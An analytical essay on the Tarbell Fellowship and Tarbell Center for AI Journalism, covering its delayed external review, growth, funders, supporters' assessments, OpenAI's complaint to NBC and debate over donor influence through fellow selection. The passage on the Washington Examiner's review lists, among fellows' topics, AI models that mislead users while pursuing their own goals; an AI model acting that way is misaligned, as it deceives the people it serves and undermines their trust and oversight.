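By the autumn of 2023 the plan had changed. Charity Entrepreneurship said an external review in October would cover only the EU fellowship, and a follow-up on Tarbell would come in March 2024. The promise to publish was also weaker, since donors would get the full review by default but the public would get only as much of it as possible. An evaluation of the EU fellowship seems to have started that autumn, but it is hard to find a finished report or any sign that the Tarbell follow-up took place.

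March 2024 would have been early for an evaluation in any case, because the fellowship year had just ended and the charity expected its preferred measure of career changes to lag by at least twelve months. An evaluator that month would have missed Henshall's move to Open Philanthropy.

The bigger problem is that the charity made the decisions the review was supposed to inform without waiting for the review. By September 2023 it had narrowed the fellowship to AI and was recruiting a second cohort. Open Philanthropy recommended its grant the same month. A grant of that size suggests some approval, but Open Philanthropy did not assess the first fellows' writing in its short public note.

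### A much larger programme

Most of the later judgements are about a much larger programme. The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (2025). In September 2025 the Tarbell Center appealed for donations on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. The Center said it had made 25 placements of early-career journalists, and that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism roles at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had taken Center-funded extensions, or had gone into "impactful roles outside of journalism", which would describe Henshall.

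The Center didn't say how many alumni it was counting. If it counted the five full-time fellows of 2023 and the seven of 2024, 42% is five people out of twelve. Many of the 25 placements had barely started, because they include members of the 2025 cohort, whose nine months in a newsroom began only that September.

The fellowship is also aimed less at beginners than it was. For 2027–28, the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

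The fellowship is now one of several programmes at the Tarbell Center. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Center would give $10 million to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, adds that the Center had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. NPR, the American public broadcaster, received the first new grants, with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that will report on AI, politics and money.

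Trace's page on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists almost $26 million in grants since 2022, including the early grants to Training for Good. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of that money.

### What supporters thought of it

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave the most specific praise. In September 2025 he recommended a $10,000 donation on the Center's Manifund page, citing his experience of being interviewed by several Tarbell journalists. He wrote that they had less experience than their senior colleagues but often asked better questions and wrote better articles. He said they had read the paper they were asking about, made far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and pressed him on the limitations of the work. He added that "better" did not mean they shared his opinions.

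Hobbhahn's praise is good evidence that the reporting was accurate, since a researcher can easily tell whether a reporter has understood his paper. It's less useful for judging whether the coverage as a whole was fair, because he saw only the articles for which fellows interviewed him, and he works on the risks that the programme wants reporters to cover. He also didn't name the journalists. Henshall was the only member of the first cohort who regularly wrote about AI, so the praise can apply to the 2023 fellows only if Henshall was one of the journalists he meant.

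Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, wrote in October 2025 that Tarbell had probably done more than anyone else for AI journalism, and he took Hobbhahn's comment as a great sign. He gave $7,500 despite worrying that the Center wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted he hadn't done many calculations.

Stipends for the five fellows in the first cohort came to between $175,000 and $250,000, and newsrooms hired two of them. That is roughly $90,000 to $125,000 per hire, before the cost of staff, mentors and Oxford. Whether that is a lot depends on how much one values a reporter's work and on whether Gordon would have found a job without the fellowship.

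Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, wrote in a November 2025 review that he was unsure whether this kind of journalism needed more investment, or whether people trying to do it "even need fellowships". He said that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material. He still thought a small amount of money per person could help people get on their feet, knew of at least one fellow who had gone on to do good work, and would have been happy to see the Center get more funding.

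In the 2023 cohort, his doubt applies more strongly to Gordon and Rafiei than to Henshall, who was new to newsrooms. There was also less AI reporting when Crosson designed the fellowship, before ChatGPT came out, although he wasn't recruiting for AI reporting then. Hobbhahn complained that the average journalist's articles contained mistakes, which more reporting of the same kind wouldn't fix.

These reviewers all came from the circle of people who worry about AI risk, and none had done anything like the external review that Training for Good once planned. The appeal on Manifund raised only $28,650, nearly all of it from three people, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with existential risk, had offered to match up to $200,000. The Center returned the money in September 2026 to protest Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, a former executive in the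 failed FTX cryptocurrency group.

### OpenAI's complaint and the charge of influence

The press took little interest in the fellowship until a fellow wrote about OpenAI. On 15 October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company said it was trying to intimidate them with subpoenas issued in its legal battle with Elon Musk. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI and had given money to the Tarbell Center.

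Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about this connection. OpenAI objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the facts in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Although the institute's gift was only $150,000 on Trace's figures, or about 1% of everything the Center has received, readers should have known about it from the start. NBC seems to have told them only because the subject of the story objected.

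On 14 November the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, argued more broadly that donors sceptical of AI were paying to put reporters into major newsrooms, where they wrote stories that amplified the donors' concerns. It reviewed the 2025 cohort's articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Fellows had also written about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals.

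This list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Examiner did not compare the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters, and plenty of reporters with no link to effective altruism write about deepfakes, cheating and electricity. The Examiner also found some favourable stories but pointed out that the same fellows often wrote negative ones, which one would expect of any reporter on the subject.

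Its point about money is stronger. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow one month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff can keep a reporter whose salary someone else pays, so the subject that donors fund is protected from cuts that affect other subjects.

Crosson answered that the Center keeps strict editorial independence from its donors, and that "our fellows and their host newsrooms maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". He told Tani that the Center never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder had no part in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of TIME, where three of the first five fellows worked.

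Tani thought fellows had produced interesting work and scoops, including some that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he suggested that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors may want to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the story. Semafor, his own employer, had hired Hammer after the first fellowship. In 2025 it took on another Tarbell fellow but, for reasons Tani didn't explain, ended the agreement within weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

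In *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece I Have Ever Read*, a blogger later mocked a newspaper attack on effective altruism that had presented the Center as a way for the movement to spread its message. The blogger replied that the funding was already public and that there is nothing sinister about paying people to report on an important subject. This addresses the suggestion of secrecy, but a donor can still have influence when the funding is public.

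### Editing and hiring

Crosson's reply is convincing on the charge that donors edit the stories. Neither the Examiner nor OpenAI, in the complaint Tani described, cited a case of a donor or the Center ordering, changing or stopping an article. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Roose has also said the Center did not interfere when it worked with Newton's publication, Platformer, though he said so as the Center was giving their new podcast $480,000.

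It is less convincing on hiring. Downes, who writes about education and technology, pointed out that Tarbell had "already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". An editor may have complete control over what a reporter publishes, but reporters suggest many of their own stories and decide whom to call, so whoever chooses the reporter has some effect on the coverage even without speaking to the editor.

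Newsrooms help choose the fellows. In the 2027–28 timetable, candidates interview with the Center and then with newsrooms, so an editor can presumably turn down anyone who seems to be a campaigner. But the editor is choosing among people the Center has already approved, all of whom will cover AI. A newspaper that would have spent its own money on a health reporter may well accept a free AI reporter, in which case the donors have changed what the paper covers, even if they never see a draft.

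The Tarbell Center is fairly open about wanting to change coverage. In its 2025 appeal, it listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI among the reasons newsrooms would not treat the subject urgently enough. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who understood those risks deeply. Someone who thinks this is a good aim could still think that "complete autonomy" leaves out an important part of the arrangement.

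The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism also promises to select fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". On Idealist, a non-profit jobs site, it makes a similar promise but adds that some of its programmes have priority focus areas. But when it recruited the 2025 cohort on the EA Forum, it said that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence".

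Concern about risks isn't much of an ideology. Most people who follow AI are worried about something, and a concerned reporter can still be fair. The Center may also have worded the post for the forum's readers, and may not have made the promise until after it had chosen that cohort. Still, the call is inconsistent with the promise, because a person who had studied AI closely and decided that the dangers were exaggerated would have the understanding the Center asks for but would not be its ideal applicant.

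The Tarbell Center's next call for applications described the ideal applicants differently. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes them as "thinking deeply about the implications" of transformative AI, which a sceptic could also do. It isn't clear whether the criticism prompted the change.

Sawyer Bernath, the Center's operations director, had already argued on the forum that it shouldn't hire only people who fear human extinction. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), Bernath wrote that the staff were probably wrong about some things and wouldn't find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Bernath added that editors were far more interested in ordinary AI stories. If the Center filled newsrooms with reporters who shared its fears, Bernath wrote, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right".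 Bernath worried that this would damage the whole cause of reducing existential risk from AI.

These are personal views in a recruiting post, but they are the best evidence that the Center takes the problem seriously. They also show why its critics are suspicious, since Bernath defends having a variety of views partly because it is good for journalism and partly because it is good for the cause.

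### How much of this applies to 2023

The particular conflict at NBC could not have arisen with the first cohort. The Examiner concluded from tax filings that the Future of Life Institute made its gift after 2023, and a civic technology directory's entry on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism dates the gift to 2024. The same entry dates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support to 2024 and 2025, and lists the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation as funders for 2023. Open Philanthropy's grant came about halfway through the fellowship year.

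The charge that donors chose what the fellows covered is also weak for that year. The programme had not required anyone to cover AI, and much of what the fellows at TIME wrote was ordinary news, with rather little about the donors' favourite causes.

The charge about selection fits the first cohort better than the later ones. For that cohort, Crosson's team asked applicants for a commitment to improving the world, did not promise to ignore their ideology, and held the final interview without a newsroom present. TIME and Coda could still turn down the fellows it chose.

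Henshall's case most closely resembles the later dispute. Open Philanthropy, which probably paid for his last months at TIME, had its own views on how governments should regulate AI. There is no sign that it influenced his articles, but readers of his reports on AI lobbying had good reason to want to know who was paying him, as NBC's readers did a year and a half later.
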